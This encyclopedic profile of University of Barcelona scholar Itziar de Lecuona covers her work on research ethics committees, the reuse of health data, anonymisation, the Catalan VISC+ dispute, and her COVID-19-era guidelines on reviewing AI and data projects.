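# Itziar de Lecuona: Bioethics and Law Scholar at the University of Barcelona

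## The Bioethics and Law Observatory and De Lecuona's legal training, 1995–2013

Itziar de Lecuona (born Barcelona, 1976) is a Spanish legal scholar and a professor in the Department of Medicine at the University of Barcelona. She studies how ethics committees should review research that uses health data, artificial intelligence and genetic technologies. Since 2021 she has directed the university's Bioethics and Law Observatory, a research centre on the ethical, legal and social aspects of biomedicine and biotechnology. Many online profiles still list her as deputy director, a post she held from 2014 to 2021. Since 3 February 2026 she has also held the Observatory's UNESCO Chair in Bioethics, a programme of teaching, research and international networks. As of 2026, the Observatory's *Our team* page also lists her as academic secretary of the Faculty of Medicine and Health Sciences, director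 of the Observatory's journal and principal investigator of BIOEVAINNOLAW, a state-funded project on unresolved questions in the review of health research.

### The centre María Casado built

María Casado, a professor of philosophy of law, founded the Observatory in 1995 and directed it until 2021. She also founded the master's degree in bioethics and law that de Lecuona took, and a journal, the *Revista de Bioética y Derecho*. The Observatory's *María Casado* page lists her past seats on the bioethics committees of Spain and Catalonia, and her membership of the national commission on forensic uses of DNA. In 2006 the Catalan government gave her its Narcís Monturiol award for her contribution to scientific and technological progress, according to the University of Barcelona's *Maria Casado Gonzalez* profile. In 2007 UNESCO awarded the university its Chair in Bioethics, and Casado was the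 first to hold it. It is the only UNESCO chair in this field in Spain, and was meant to extend the Observatory's work abroad, especially to Latin America.

The Chair's statement of its aims, the Bioethics and Law Observatory's *UNESCO Chair in Bioethics at University of Barcelona*, describes a "multidisciplinary, flexible and secular bioethics" within the framework of recognised human rights. In practice, an argument must start from a right that states have accepted in a declaration or a treaty, such as privacy or physical integrity. Religious doctrine and the medical profession's own code cannot replace that right. Under this approach, research on embryos raises the questions of whose rights are at stake and what the law should permit.

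The Observatory's board today includes a neurologist, a geneticist and a cell biologist alongside its lawyers and philosophers. Since 2000 its Opinion Group, a working group on disputed questions, has published open-access documents with recommendations on topics such as embryo research, egg donation, conscientious objection and abortion. These are written for legislators and the press as much as for other academics. The Chair added plans for scholarships, training for hospital staff in countries with few specialists, and a support programme for ethics committees.

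De Lecuona has never claimed that a human-rights framework settles hard cases by itself. Her 2009 chapter, *Los comités de ética como mecanismos de aplicación de la Declaración Universal*, acknowledges that even scientific societies cannot agree among themselves on embryonic stem cells or the termination of pregnancy. It proposes handling such cases through ethics committees, which became her subject. Committee members would have different training, argue from the particular case, and be required to declare their interests.

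### Degrees, first posts and the thesis

De Lecuona earned her law degree, master's in bioethics and law, and doctorate in law at the University of Barcelona. According to the Bioethics and Law Observatory's notice of her appointment as director, she began her academic career there in 2001. The notice also lists undated research stays at the UNESCO Bioethics Programme in Paris, the CIRSFID research centre of the University of Bologna, and the Carlos III Institute of Health, the Spanish state's health research institute in Madrid. The UNESCO stay closely matches the subject of her early writing, most of which refers to UNESCO's declarations on ethics committees.

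When the Bioethics and Law Observatory announced her as chairholder in 2026, it traced her research on ethics committees and personal data back to her doctoral thesis. Neither that announcement nor her official University of Barcelona *CV* gives the thesis's title, year or supervisor. She must have completed it between September 2007, when she signed an article as a law graduate with a master's degree, and January 2012, when the Observatory's journal called her "Dra.". Her book on ethics committees, published at the end of 2011, shares the thesis's subject and may well draw on it, but the journal's notice of the book does not describe it as a thesis.

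By 2013 she was teaching in the Department of Public Health. Her article *Regulación internacional de los comités de ética en investigación biomédica* (2013) gives her position as *profesora asociada*. In Spanish universities this is a part-time teaching contract, not the equivalent of the English rank of associate professor.

### What a research ethics committee is for

A research ethics committee judges whether a study involving people, their samples or their data is scientifically valid, socially useful and fair to those who take part. Under the Spanish rules in force when de Lecuona began to publish, no drug trial could begin without a favourable report from the committee. The committee had to examine the scientific design, the investigator's competence, how consent would be obtained, how participants would be selected, the balance of benefit and risk, and the compensation for possible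 harm.

Such committees arose because people stopped trusting researchers' consciences alone. In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners, and set out ten rules for permissible experiments, beginning with voluntary consent. The rules left it to the experimenter to ensure that consent was real. The World Medical Association adopted its own principles, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964, and added review by an independent committee in the 1975 revision. In the United States, public anger over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease, led Congress to set up a national commission. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 gave review committees a role in weighing risks against benefits.

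Hospitals had meanwhile formed committees because intensive care and dialysis confronted doctors with choices that medical knowledge alone could not settle. In her 2009 chapter, de Lecuona cites the committee at the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center as an early case. These committees advise on the treatment of patients and do not authorise research.

European law made the duty of review binding. The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and biomedicine, dates from 4 April 1997 and came into force in Spain on 1 January 2000. It puts the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. Article 16 allows research on a person only if a competent body has approved the project after an independent examination of its scientific merit and a multidisciplinary review of its ethical acceptability. Each state decides which body that is.

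The preamble of Spain's Biomedical Research Act, published in the official state gazette (BOE) as *Ley 14/2007, de 3 de julio, de Investigación biomédica* (2007), follows the Convention in putting the participant's health, interest and well-being above the interest of society or science. Article 12 establishes Research Ethics Committees at research centres. These committees must check the methodological, ethical and legal aspects of any study that intervenes in human beings or uses human biological samples. Their members must be independent of sponsors and investigators and come from several disciplines. Drug trials remained under separate legislation, with their own committees. The Act also created the Bioethics Committee of Spain, a national advisory body.

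### Protection or paperwork: the writings of 2007 to 2013

Two months after the Act, in September 2007, de Lecuona published a short survey of the Spanish rules in the *Revista de Bioética y Derecho*. She argued that the law now gave ethics committees a fixed role beyond moral reflection, and she described them as a means of social regulation whose fundamental aim is to protect the person. The Act mattered to her because it addressed an old complaint that the existing research committees covered only drug trials, although people can also be harmed in other kinds of study.

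She also noted that the rules were uneven. The national decree on drug trials required at least nine committee members, whereas a Catalan decree of 2006 required ten, including one with some knowledge of bioethics, and directed committees to aim for at least half women. In her last paragraph, she wrote that somebody would now have to ask whether committees are effective and what abilities their members need.

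In the 2009 chapter, de Lecuona defended ethics committees in an international context. UNESCO had adopted its Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights in 2005. Under Article 19, states should set up independent, multidisciplinary and pluralist committees to assess research, advise on clinical cases, evaluate scientific advances and encourage public debate. De Lecuona reviewed the Declaration's many criticisms. Some critics held that one text could not cover both human rights and bioethics, because the first belongs to law and the second to philosophy. Others thought the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was sufficient. Still others objected that UNESCO was intruding on the World Health Organization's remit, or that the principles were too vague to guide anyone.

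De Lecuona replied that the Declaration specifies how states should apply its principles, namely through committees, and that this is worth more than another attempt at a binding treaty. She observed that states systematically break many of the treaties they have ratified. This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, because a committee can give a general principle a definite meaning in a particular case. It does not address the complaint about UNESCO's competence. It also depends on the committees working, and she acknowledged in the same chapter that their effectiveness was still debated.

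The legal publisher Civitas published the book on 30 December 2011, with a prologue by Casado. An unsigned notice in the Observatory's journal, *Los Comités de Ética como mecanismos de protección en investigación biomédica* (2012), recommends it to lawyers, researchers and committee members who have to work with a complicated body of rules. Most of de Lecuona's *Los comités de ética como mecanismos* is a close legal analysis of those rules. It describes the duties of each type of Spanish committee before, during and after a study. It also identifies powers that go well beyond approving applications. Under the 2007 Act, for instance, committees have wide discretion over the use of stored human samples and may arbitrate conflicts over research.

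In the last section of the book's first part, "El riesgo de instrumentalización de los comités de ética: la bioética como biopolítica", de Lecuona warns that others may use ethics committees for their own ends. She follows M. Therese Lysaught, who argued in 2009 that research ethics can become a form of "biopolitics", a way of managing populations, because it helps to supply the compliant bodies that international research needs. In 2013 de Lecuona referred readers back to these pages while discussing countries with weak health systems and gaps in their law, where drug companies can run studies more cheaply and payments make it easy to recruit volunteers. A committee there might approve every form correctly and still serve mainly to make the arrangement respectable, which is worse than merely failing to protect people because it gives cover to those who exploit them.

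The 2013 article contains the most direct statement of her position, that committees protect people and are not "mere bureaucratic agencies". The article examines this position in light of the Council of Europe's Additional Protocol on Biomedical Research. The Protocol, a treaty supplementing the Oviedo Convention, opened for signature in January 2005 and came into force in September 2007. The Convention refers to a competent body, whereas the Protocol refers to ethics committees and has a chapter on them. Under the Protocol, states must protect the committee from outside pressure to reach a particular conclusion. Members must declare any circumstance that could lead to a conflict of interest, and those with such a conflict may not take part in assessing the project concerned.

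De Lecuona writes that conflicts of interest are inherent in research and that having one is not an ethical failing, but hiding it or handling it badly is, and can endanger participants' health or even their lives. The Protocol's explanatory report includes family, professional, academic and political interests as well as financial ones. According to the report, committees should also have lay members, with no experience of biomedical research, who can raise the community's concerns. The committee must give reasons for its opinion, which the authorities rely on when deciding whether to authorise research.

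The Protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and by April 2013 only eight had done so: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Georgia, Hungary, Montenegro, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. Most were in the region where the Council of Europe had run a cooperation programme on ethical review between 1997 and 2004. Germany, France and the United Kingdom had not ratified it, and Spain had neither signed nor ratified it. The Protocol required a re-examination within five years of its entry into force, but de Lecuona found no sign of one. She still thought the Protocol apt and precise, and wanted states to adapt their laws to it. This was a more favourable view of binding treaties than she had taken in 2009, though the small number of ratifications somewhat supports her earlier doubts.

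Her claim is well supported as a statement about the law. A committee that can stop a study before it starts, must explain its decisions and has duties until the study ends does more than process paperwork. Other jurists started from the same position. *La evaluación de la investigación biomédica* (Romeo Casabona, 2013) opens with the need for an independent body to supervise respect for ethical and legal rules. De Lecuona showed which powers the rules give committees, but legal analysis cannot establish whether committees protect people in practice. Finding out how often a committee uses its powers to stop or correct a bad study would require examining its decisions.

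De Lecuona and José Luis Molina of the Autonomous University of Barcelona coordinated a June 2025 issue of the Bioethics and Law Observatory's journal. The Observatory's call for papers describes university research committees as acting "primarily in a reactive manner", to meet the conditions of funding calls, and as lacking the clear regulation that governs clinical trials. This is close to the paperwork she had argued against. It suggests that her claim is strongest for drug trials, where the law accredits the committee and defines its task, and weakest for universities.

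The Protocol's scope also worried her. It covers interviews and questionnaires, because these can cause psychological harm, but excludes research on in vitro embryos and dead bodies. It also does not regulate research on stored samples or archived personal data, although an ethics committee is expected to examine such projects. For a study that used only existing records, the committee's judgement was nearly all the protection the Protocol offered.

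## Deputy director and committee member: the turn to health data, 2012–2019

In 2012 de Lecuona joined the research ethics committee of the Hospital Clínic, a large teaching hospital in Barcelona. Studies that use only existing records became her main subject after that, partly because of what she saw as a reviewer. In 2014 she became deputy director of the Bioethics and Law Observatory under Casado and held the post until 2021. The Observatory credits her with developing its research, teaching and international work in those years.

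In January 2015 de Lecuona was a *professora lectora*, a tenure-track lecturer, in the university's Department of Public Health. By January 2018, when she submitted *Evaluación de los aspectos metodológicos, éticos, legales y sociales de proyectos* (2018) to the public health journal *Gaceta Sanitaria*, she was in the Department of Medicine. She was an associate professor there by 2021.

Research on patients needs approval, so a medical faculty has work for a lawyer. *Ética e investigación* (Costa, Cassany and colleagues, 2017) explains that Catalan rules require every clinical research ethics committee to include a lawyer who specialises in research. The lawyer reads the same study protocol as the doctors but looks for different faults. In *La tendencia a la mercantilización de partes del cuerpo humano* (2017), de Lecuona writes that protocols she saw in her committee work often stated that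 blood or tissue would become the property of a drug company, or that participants would not be told of genetic findings that mattered to them. She considered both unacceptable under Spanish rules, and the sponsor had to comply or give up the study.

### Committees and advisory boards

Some of the bodies she sat on could stop a study, while others only gave advice. Except in the last row, the dates below come from her current Bioethics and Law Observatory profile, *Itziar de Lecuona*.

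| Body | Her dates | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| University of Barcelona Bioethics Commission | 2011–2023 | Reviews the university's research projects |
| Hospital Clínic research ethics committee | 2012–2020 | Approves or rejects studies, and requests for stored samples |
| League of European Research Universities (LERU), groups on research integrity and on ethics in EU-funded research | 2012–2018 | Advise on policy |
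| EIT Health, ethical, legal and social board | 2014–2020 | Advises an EU-backed network that brings health products to market |
| Bioethics Committee of Catalonia | 2015–2020 | Issues opinions and reports, but authorises no studies |
| Big Data CoE Barcelona, advisory council | 2015–2019 | Advises a centre that promotes large-scale data analysis |
| Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC) ethics committee | From 2020 or 2021 | Reviews the university's research projects |

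The dates of her membership in the LERU integrity group are uncertain. Her University of Barcelona CV, written after she became director in 2021, still lists her as a member, but the Observatory's profile gives an end date of 2018. The 2018 date is more reliable because the profile is more recent, since it records a seat that ended in 2023.

At the Hospital Clínic her committee also oversaw the biobank, a non-profit store of human samples for research. Anyone who wanted samples had to apply, and a refusal on ethical grounds was binding. The committee decided when donors should be told individually about the use of their samples or about results relevant to their health. In 2015 de Lecuona and eight colleagues won a prize at Spain's national biobank congress for a talk on "unreasonable effort", the legal test that can let a committee release old samples without asking the donors again.

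The Catalan government appointed her to the Bioethics Committee of Catalonia for five years. She contributed to its 2017 report on clinical trials, which described an overburdened review system. Catalonia had 32 of Spain's 127 accredited committees, and Catalan committees led the review of 44.3% of the trials assessed in 2015. These committees also had to judge health apps, gene therapy and data projects. According to Costa and colleagues, deadlines had replaced discussion among several disciplines with quick reviews by small, specialised groups.

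The Polytechnic (UPC) created its committee on 1 April 2020, later than some lists of her posts might suggest. In its first period of work, from July 2020 through 2021, the committee received 28 applications. UPC's *Memòria d'Activitats 2021* (2021) classes 21 of them as research with people, eight as involving personal data and two as involving AI, with some counted more than once.

Her seats at EIT Health and the Big Data centre placed her close to the data economy she was criticising. In the 2017 chapter, she cites EIT Health as an example of the pressure on academics to commercialise their knowledge, and declares in a footnote that she sits on its board.

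### The VISC+ dispute

VISC+ was a Catalan government project, begun in 2013, to reuse the records of patients in the public health system. Its name stands for "more value to Catalonia's health information". The project would have linked several databases, including the clinical history that hospitals and health centres share, and supplied the anonymised data for research and innovation.

The Observatory published its objections in January 2015 in *Document sobre bioètica i Big Data de salut*. Llàcer, Casado and Buisan coordinated the Opinion Group's work on the document. De Lecuona was one of 30 listed contributors, and she later developed many of its arguments.

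Patients had given their data in order to be treated, and nobody had told them companies might use it. The project's promise to "add value" could mean better research or simply selling the records. A private contractor would receive the data for a fee and also help check that it was anonymous. Llàcer and colleagues argued that a government ruling was too weak a legal basis for this. They asked for express consent to new uses and for a body independent of everyone involved to supervise the data.

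*El valor y el precio de los datos personales de salud*, by de Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada, recounts how the project ended. The Bioethics Committee of Catalonia endorsed VISC+ after the project's promoters accepted changes on governance, permitted purposes, patients' rights and transparency. The Catalan parliament, however, asked the government in 2014 to suspend the tender until the public had been consulted, and in 2016 it asked for a public programme whose data could not be sold to private companies. A successor, PADRIS, followed in 2017. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada report that the government used the Observatory's recommendations in redesigning the project, but they also credit campaigners for public health care with the pressure that stopped VISC+.

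PADRIS did not satisfy them either. Only research centres funded by the Catalan government could use the data, but those centres often work with private partners, and nobody had explained what would happen then. Patients were included unless they objected. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada wanted a simple way to opt out, and thought it unacceptable to require an email or a reason.

### The argument against commodification

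De Lecuona uses "commodification" to mean treating the human body, its parts and personal data as goods to be traded. Her 2017 chapter starts from two legal rules. Article 21 of the Oviedo Convention prohibits financial gain from the body and its parts as such. Under Spain's Biomedical Research Act, donors give samples for free and waive any financial claim on the results.

She then describes practices that are hard to reconcile with those rules. Brokers offered to place biobank samples with clients for money and demanded exclusive commercial rights, although the donors had given the samples for free. A biobank short of funds had a reason to agree, and a sale could be presented to the committee as a research project. In another of her examples, a travel agency arranges hospital visits for participants in a study of Parkinson's disease. It asks about their favourite food and means of transport,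 even if they live within walking distance. The answers are of no use to the study but help to build a consumer profile.

De Lecuona wants health data, like body parts, kept out of commerce. Data can harm its owner long after the study ends, for example if an insurer obtains it. She imagines a person with Alzheimer's who, years before the diagnosis, began receiving advertisements for memory apps and care homes because an algorithm had predicted the disease. To separate research from business, she wants committees to ask who will transfer the data, how, for what purpose, when and for how long.

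She considers the reply that donors should get a share of any profit, and answers that Spanish law has already settled the matter by requiring donors to waive payment. This answer is weak because a critic could say that the law should change. Her better argument is that people give samples and data because they trust that the public will benefit, and a hidden sale exploits that trust. This objection would still hold if the price were fair, but it would be much weaker if donors knew about the sale and agreed to it.

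She also gives too little support for the step from samples to data. Article 21 covers the body and its parts and does not mention information. European data law protects personal data but also provides for its free movement within the EU, so it does not place data outside the market. In its more moderate 2015 document, the Observatory accepted profit as a legitimate aim, provided that rights came first and the public received a return fixed in advance. De Lecuona herself says that research need not be wholly non-profit and concedes that keeping health data out of commerce seems impossible in a market society.

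Her evidence comes mostly from unnamed projects she reviewed and from a 2016 report in *El País* on tumour samples sold abroad. This evidence shows that such proposals reach committees, but not how common they are.

### The 2018 article

The *Gaceta Sanitaria* article turned these concerns into advice for committees. It appeared online on 31 May 2018, six days after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply.

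De Lecuona begins with how large-scale analysis changes research. Researchers used to collect data to answer a question, but now they can combine existing databases and look for correlations that nobody had in mind when the data was collected. The results may reveal a drug's side effects sooner or help to tailor treatment. But details that are irrelevant to the lead researcher may be valuable to a sponsor, which could be a bank, a phone company or a food company. Unknown future uses also make it hard to limit data to a stated purpose or to collect no more than is necessary.

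The Regulation requires organisations to show in advance how they will protect people. Those running large-scale projects with health data must assess the likely effect on people's rights before they start and involve a data protection officer. Privacy must be part of the design, with the least intrusive settings as the default. People gained stronger rights to obtain a copy of their data, have it erased and object to automated decisions. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. In the 2017 chapter, de Lecuona wrote that the Regulation left much to be desired on the problems she was discussing, but she and Villalobos-Quesada later called it a radical change in the citizen's favour.

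#### Why a consent form cannot promise anonymity

Anonymisation permanently breaks the link between data and person. Pseudonymisation replaces the person's details with a code, which whoever holds the key can reverse. Pseudonymised data remains personal data under the Regulation, while truly anonymous data falls outside it. A research team that wrongly calls its data anonymous can therefore deprive participants of legal protection.

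De Lecuona argues that consent forms assumed anonymous data would stay anonymous, and that this assumption no longer holds. Re-identification means working out whom a record describes, usually by matching it with other data. As an example, she says that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to identify a very high percentage of people, citing a 2000 paper by the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*.

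Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If 10,000 people live in a postcode and their birth dates are evenly spread, about 84% of them have a combination that nobody else there shares. In a postcode of 40,000, the share falls to about 50%. Sweeney estimated from census data that 87% of the United States population was unique in this way. In 2006 Philippe Golle repeated the analysis with newer census data and found 63%. De Lecuona gives no percentage. "Most people" is still accurate at 63%, at least for the United States, but her "very high percentage" is harder to defend. Neither figure applies directly to Spain, where postcodes differ in size.

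To identify a person who is unique in a dataset, somebody must also have a second list with names, such as a census or an electoral roll, and a reason to compare the two. A hospital can make matching much harder by releasing only the year of birth. In the postcode of 10,000 people, about 60 would then share each combination.

Long, detailed records are a more serious problem. The 2015 document cites a study of mobile phone data by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a dataset. A clinical history with years of dated visits and test results may be just as distinctive, and removing a few fields will not change that.

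In the 2017 chapter, de Lecuona wrote that anonymisation "has died", although she allowed that it might survive in a few cases. This goes too far, since a table of national averages can be anonymous, and the Observatory's own document exempted properly anonymised epidemiological studies from the need for consent. Her practical advice is sounder. She recommends that committees remove the word "anonymisation" from research protocols, assume that re-identification is possible, and make sure that participants know about the risk, which should always be small.

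#### What committees should ask instead

De Lecuona thinks committees have worried too much about consent and too little about what happens to the data afterwards. Her article asks them to establish:

- which data the project needs, what it is for, and where and for how long it will be stored
- who is responsible for the data and who will have access to it, including contractors and recipients abroad
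- how the team will separate names from records, and what it will do to prevent a security breach
- what the impact assessment found
- how participants can exercise their rights over their data
- whether the proposal has a sound scientific basis or is really a commercial product.

She also wants each committee to include a data scientist, because what looks like an ethical problem may be a technical one. She thinks hospitals should link clinical histories with other databases on their own systems instead of sending the records out, and that somebody, perhaps a special committee with lay members, should keep track of how the data is used after approval.

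De Lecuona recognises that reading an impact assessment properly takes time and that haste leads to superficial approvals. She proposes an arrangement somewhere between volunteering and a paid profession, but does not say what it would cost or who would pay. In 2017 she had dismissed the usual complaint that committees lack time and money as a "fallacy", arguing that research generates enough money to fund them. The research system as a whole may generate enough, but that does not help a committee with no claim on the money. The article does not test its questions on an actual project, so it cannot show whether they would catch cases that the older review missed.

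### Three European projects

De Lecuona also worked on these questions within research teams, on three projects funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. The Observatory's annual report, *Memoria Anual 2021* (2021), lists the projects' dates and leaders.

NESTORE ran from September 2017 to August 2021 under Maria Renata Guarneri of the Politecnico di Milano. It developed a virtual coach to help older people keep up their everyday activities. De Lecuona took part in NESTORE, which was close to the market for "ageing well" technology that she had criticised in her 2017 chapter.

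The other two projects concern cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, and in particular decompensation, the stage at which it begins to cause serious complications. MICROB-PREDICT, led by Jonel Trebicka, was planned to run from January 2019 to December 2025. Its researchers looked for signs in the body's microbes that could predict decompensation and the response to treatment. De Lecuona led the University of Barcelona team, which according to the project handled participant information and consent, research integrity and data protection monitoring.

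DECISION, led by Pierre-Emmanuel Rautou of the University of Paris, was a project to find new treatment combinations for patients who had already reached that stage. It was planned to run from April 2020 to September 2025, and de Lecuona was responsible for its ethical, legal and socio-economic work. In these projects, she could help improve a consent form or a data plan before any committee saw it, but as a member of the consortium she could not provide the independent review that the law requires.

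## Advice and guidelines on AI and health data in the pandemic, 2020–2021

During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers and members of parliament faced the questions de Lecuona had raised in her 2018 article. Hospitals wanted to predict which patients would become seriously ill, governments wanted contact-tracing phone apps, and both needed personal data quickly. From 2020 to 2022, de Lecuona sat on the multidisciplinary working group that advised Spain's Ministry of Science and Innovation on the scientific aspects of COVID-19. In October 2020, the group produced a report on data in the epidemic and the digital development of the health system. She cited the report that autumn when she complained that public health systems had no cloud services of their own and that researchers had no academic cloud for sharing data.

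### Congress, the Senate and the Digital Pact

On 19 June 2020 de Lecuona testified before the health working group of the Congress of Deputies' reconstruction commission, which was preparing proposals for Spain's recovery. According to the official record, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Transcripción del Grupo de Trabajo Sanidad y Salud Pública* (2020), she accepted that a pandemic can justify restricting rights but not annulling them. She said restrictions should be temporary, proportionate and supported by scientific evidence, and she considered an immunity passport, which would certify that its holder was immune to the virus, disproportionate.

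She was more worried about what would remain after the lockdown, and warned that if digital surveillance became routine during the emergency, it could turn into a "digital confinement" with no end date. She also told the deputies that the way Spain reviewed health research had been obsolete for some time. She said companies from outside medicine were using the pandemic as a pretext to obtain patients' data.

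Congress adopted the commission's conclusions by a large majority. Lobo (2025), in *El dictamen de la Comisión Parlamentaria de Reconstrucción Social y Económica*, describes them as the result of a broad agreement among parties. The agreement covered the conclusions as a whole, so it does not show that deputies accepted de Lecuona's particular points.

In April 2021 she took part as an expert in a Senate study on regulating new technologies. Her University of Barcelona CV gives the date but not her arguments. More than 30 speakers addressed the study, on subjects ranging from cybersecurity to the metaverse, according to a press release from the conservative People's Party (PP Senado, *Esther del Brío pone en valor el estudio de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2022). When a Senate committee approved the report in September 2022, one of the party's senators said it was very dangerous to treat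 data collection and algorithms as a merely technical matter (PP Senado, *Javier Puente asegura que “es peligroso separar la ética de los algoritmos”*, 2022). De Lecuona held the same view, but with so many speakers there is no reason to credit her for the senator's position.

She also contributed to the Digital Pact for the Protection of People, a voluntary initiative of the Spanish Data Protection Agency. In an interview on her appointment as director of the Bioethics and Law Observatory in 2021, she said her contribution dealt with ethics and privacy in digital innovation.

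### The November 2020 guidelines

In November 2020 the Observatory's Opinion Group published *Pautes per avaluar projectes de recerca i innovació en salut*, guidelines for research ethics committees, in Catalan, Spanish and English. De Lecuona wrote the guidelines and coordinated contributions from 35 other people, including doctors, data protection specialists and AI researchers. Two EU projects she worked on, MICROB-PREDICT and DECISION, supported the publication, and their leaders were among the contributors. These leaders know how such projects work, but because they submit projects for review, they also have an interest in how strict the review is.

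De Lecuona calls the existing review model "outdated and ineffective". It dates from the second half of the twentieth century, when the typical study was a clinical trial and the main danger was physical injury. A project that predicts COVID-19 from medical records requires no contact with patients, and the danger is that somebody will use information from the records against them. Consent forms still included a promise of anonymity, which, as she had argued in 2018, nobody could guarantee. The review committees also lacked the technical knowledge to judge these projects, and Spain had still not issued detailed rules on their powers and composition, pending since the 2007 Biomedical Research Act. The pandemic then brought many proposals that needed quick answers.

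"Outdated" fits the committees' membership and forms better than it fits the whole model. De Lecuona still wants committees to judge scientific soundness and social value and weigh risks against benefits, as they did for drug trials. She also relies on their existing power to stop a project.

#### Eight checks applied to a hospital algorithm

The guidelines mention COVID-19 prediction systems as a typical project. To give an invented example, a hospital and a software company might want to train an algorithm on the records of past COVID-19 patients to estimate a new patient's risk of complications.

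| What the committee checks | What this could mean for the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Data protection principles | The team justifies every item it wants. Age and blood results are probably necessary, but names are not. |
| Protection against identification | The hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key. An expert checks whether rare diagnoses or admission dates could still identify somebody. |
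| Contracts with outside services | If the company uses its own servers, a contract sets the conditions and rules out other uses. |
| Data protection impact assessment | The hospital assesses the risks before the work starts, and again if the company later wants to add phone data. |
| Data management plan | The plan sets out who may reuse the records and what happens to them when the study ends. |
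| Participants' rights | Patients learn how to see, correct or withdraw their data, and how to object to a decision made by the algorithm alone. |
| The data controller | The documents name whoever is legally responsible for the data, whether the hospital, the company or both. |
| Privacy policy and legal notices | The texts must not mislead patients. The committee also settles how the company may use the hospital's name. |

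On the second check, de Lecuona says that protocols and consent forms commonly and wrongly promise anonymised data when the team will only pseudonymise it. The third deals with another bad habit, the use of free online survey tools whose owners make money from the answers. She also expands her 2018 request for a data scientist on every committee into a request for an expert on each technology.

#### Keeping data markets out

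A data market is disguised as research when a company obtains records for a study of little scientific value and then exploits them for something else. The checks make this harder. If the company in the illustration asked for patients' shopping habits, the committee could refuse because the prediction does not need them. If the company wanted to keep the records after the study, the data management plan would have to include this, and the hospital could enforce the contract. Control over the hospital's name matters because a respected hospital's approval helps to sell a product.

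These checks are weaker against a company that only wants the finished algorithm. It could return every record, obey every data protection rule and still sell a product trained on data that patients gave for their care. De Lecuona insists that such projects should have a clear social benefit, but none of the eight checks covers who owns the algorithm or what the public health system receives in return.

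The checks also depend on people outside the committee. De Lecuona asks research centres to pay for enough staff to follow projects from start to finish, and to protect the independence of the data protection officer, who advises on the impact assessment. An officer who answers to the project's leader has a reason to find its risks acceptable, and she reports that some institutions had appointed officers with conflicts of interest.

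### Symptom apps, hackathons and biased algorithms

De Lecuona explains her reasoning more fully in an article from the same autumn, *Aspectos éticos, legales y sociales del uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2020). She argues that committees should not simply block new technology, because it would be "maleficent" not to use AI and personal data for the good of patients and society, especially in a pandemic. The word refers to the duty in medical ethics to do no harm. In her view, if an algorithm could warn doctors in time to save a patient, a committee that rejected it without good reason would share the blame for the death. She also sees no need to choose between security and data protection, because a good project can provide both.

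This argument applies only to tools that work, because rejecting an app that predicts nothing deprives nobody of a benefit. The committee must therefore examine the scientific evidence before it can tell whether refusal would do harm, and committees lacked the time to do this in 2020.

Hackathons and symptom apps worried her in particular. In a hackathon, programmers and data scientists compete to write an algorithm, usually for a prize. The competitors often come from outside the hospital, and the contest may be the first step towards a larger research project. Symptom apps ask users for many personal details in a survey. Their developers approached large hospitals for ethical approval, which then served as a mark of quality for the algorithm.

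Spanish law leaves a gap in the review of such apps. It created research ethics committees to review research, which aims to produce knowledge, but not innovation, which aims to put a new product or way of working into use. Hospitals were sending innovation projects to the committees anyway, because the projects needed patients' data and somebody had to approve them. In the guidelines, de Lecuona proposes creating innovation ethics committees or giving the work to a few existing committees. Each would share a member with a research committee so that the two could exchange information.

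#### Bias and human review

De Lecuona uses the term "algorithmic discrimination" for cases where an algorithm treats people worse because of characteristics such as sex or race. Her main example, in both the article and the 2021 interview, is a recruitment algorithm that Amazon abandoned because, she says, it never chose a woman. Reuters, whose 2018 report she cites, made the narrower claim that the algorithm marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The example still supports her point that an algorithm trained on past human decisions can repeat the prejudices in those decisions.

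In medicine, a good average can hide an algorithm's poor performance for a minority group. Suppose the hospital in the illustration tests its algorithm on 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and one in ten patients in each group develops complications. The algorithm warns of 81 of the 90 cases in the majority but only 5 of the 10 in the minority. Overall, it finds 86% of cases.

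None of the eight checks would require the hospital to report the two groups separately. In the de Lecuona article, however, a committee's job includes looking for bias. She also describes a useful rule from the Council of Europe's 2017 guidelines on big data. If there are signs of discrimination, those responsible for processing the data must show that none has occurred, so patients do not have to prove bias in a system they cannot inspect.

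De Lecuona said in the interview that an algorithm should support decisions and that humans must review and correct them. Developers should examine and clean the data first, then keep checking the algorithm from trials through to everyday use. The continuous checks are the more important safeguard. A doctor can overrule a score that looks wrong for one patient, but somebody has to compare the results of many patients to notice that the algorithm misses five times as large a share of cases in one group as in another.

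Some AI systems also produce results without an intelligible explanation. In the article, de Lecuona leaves open whether a hospital should use such a system if its benefits outweigh its risks, but in the guidelines she asks legislators to discourage "black box" AI.

### Europe's dependence on American companies

Much of this data passes through equipment that hospitals do not control. According to de Lecuona, large technology companies own most of the software and cloud services used in biomedicine, and Europe depends mainly on American firms whose business is making money from data. She repeated the point in the 2021 interview. In the guidelines she calls for public European infrastructure where researchers could securely store, combine and reuse health data. Existing databases were poorly connected, which held back research and left governments without evidence they needed during the pandemic.

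She supports this with the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that taxpayers paid to develop the internet and GPS, on which technology companies built their businesses, so governments should make sure the public benefits.

De Lecuona's criticism of Radar COVID, the Spanish government's own contact-tracing app, shows that she did not think public ownership was enough to make a system trustworthy. The app cost 330,537.52 euros. She objected that the government had introduced it without an informed public debate or a proper assessment of the risks to personal data, and she pointed to serious security flaws. Citizens and expert groups advising ministries on COVID-19 had asked for the contract documents, which included a pilot test on the island of La Gomera. The government refused, citing the commercial interests of Indra, the company that won the contract. De Lecuona published her criticism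 while she was advising one of those ministries.

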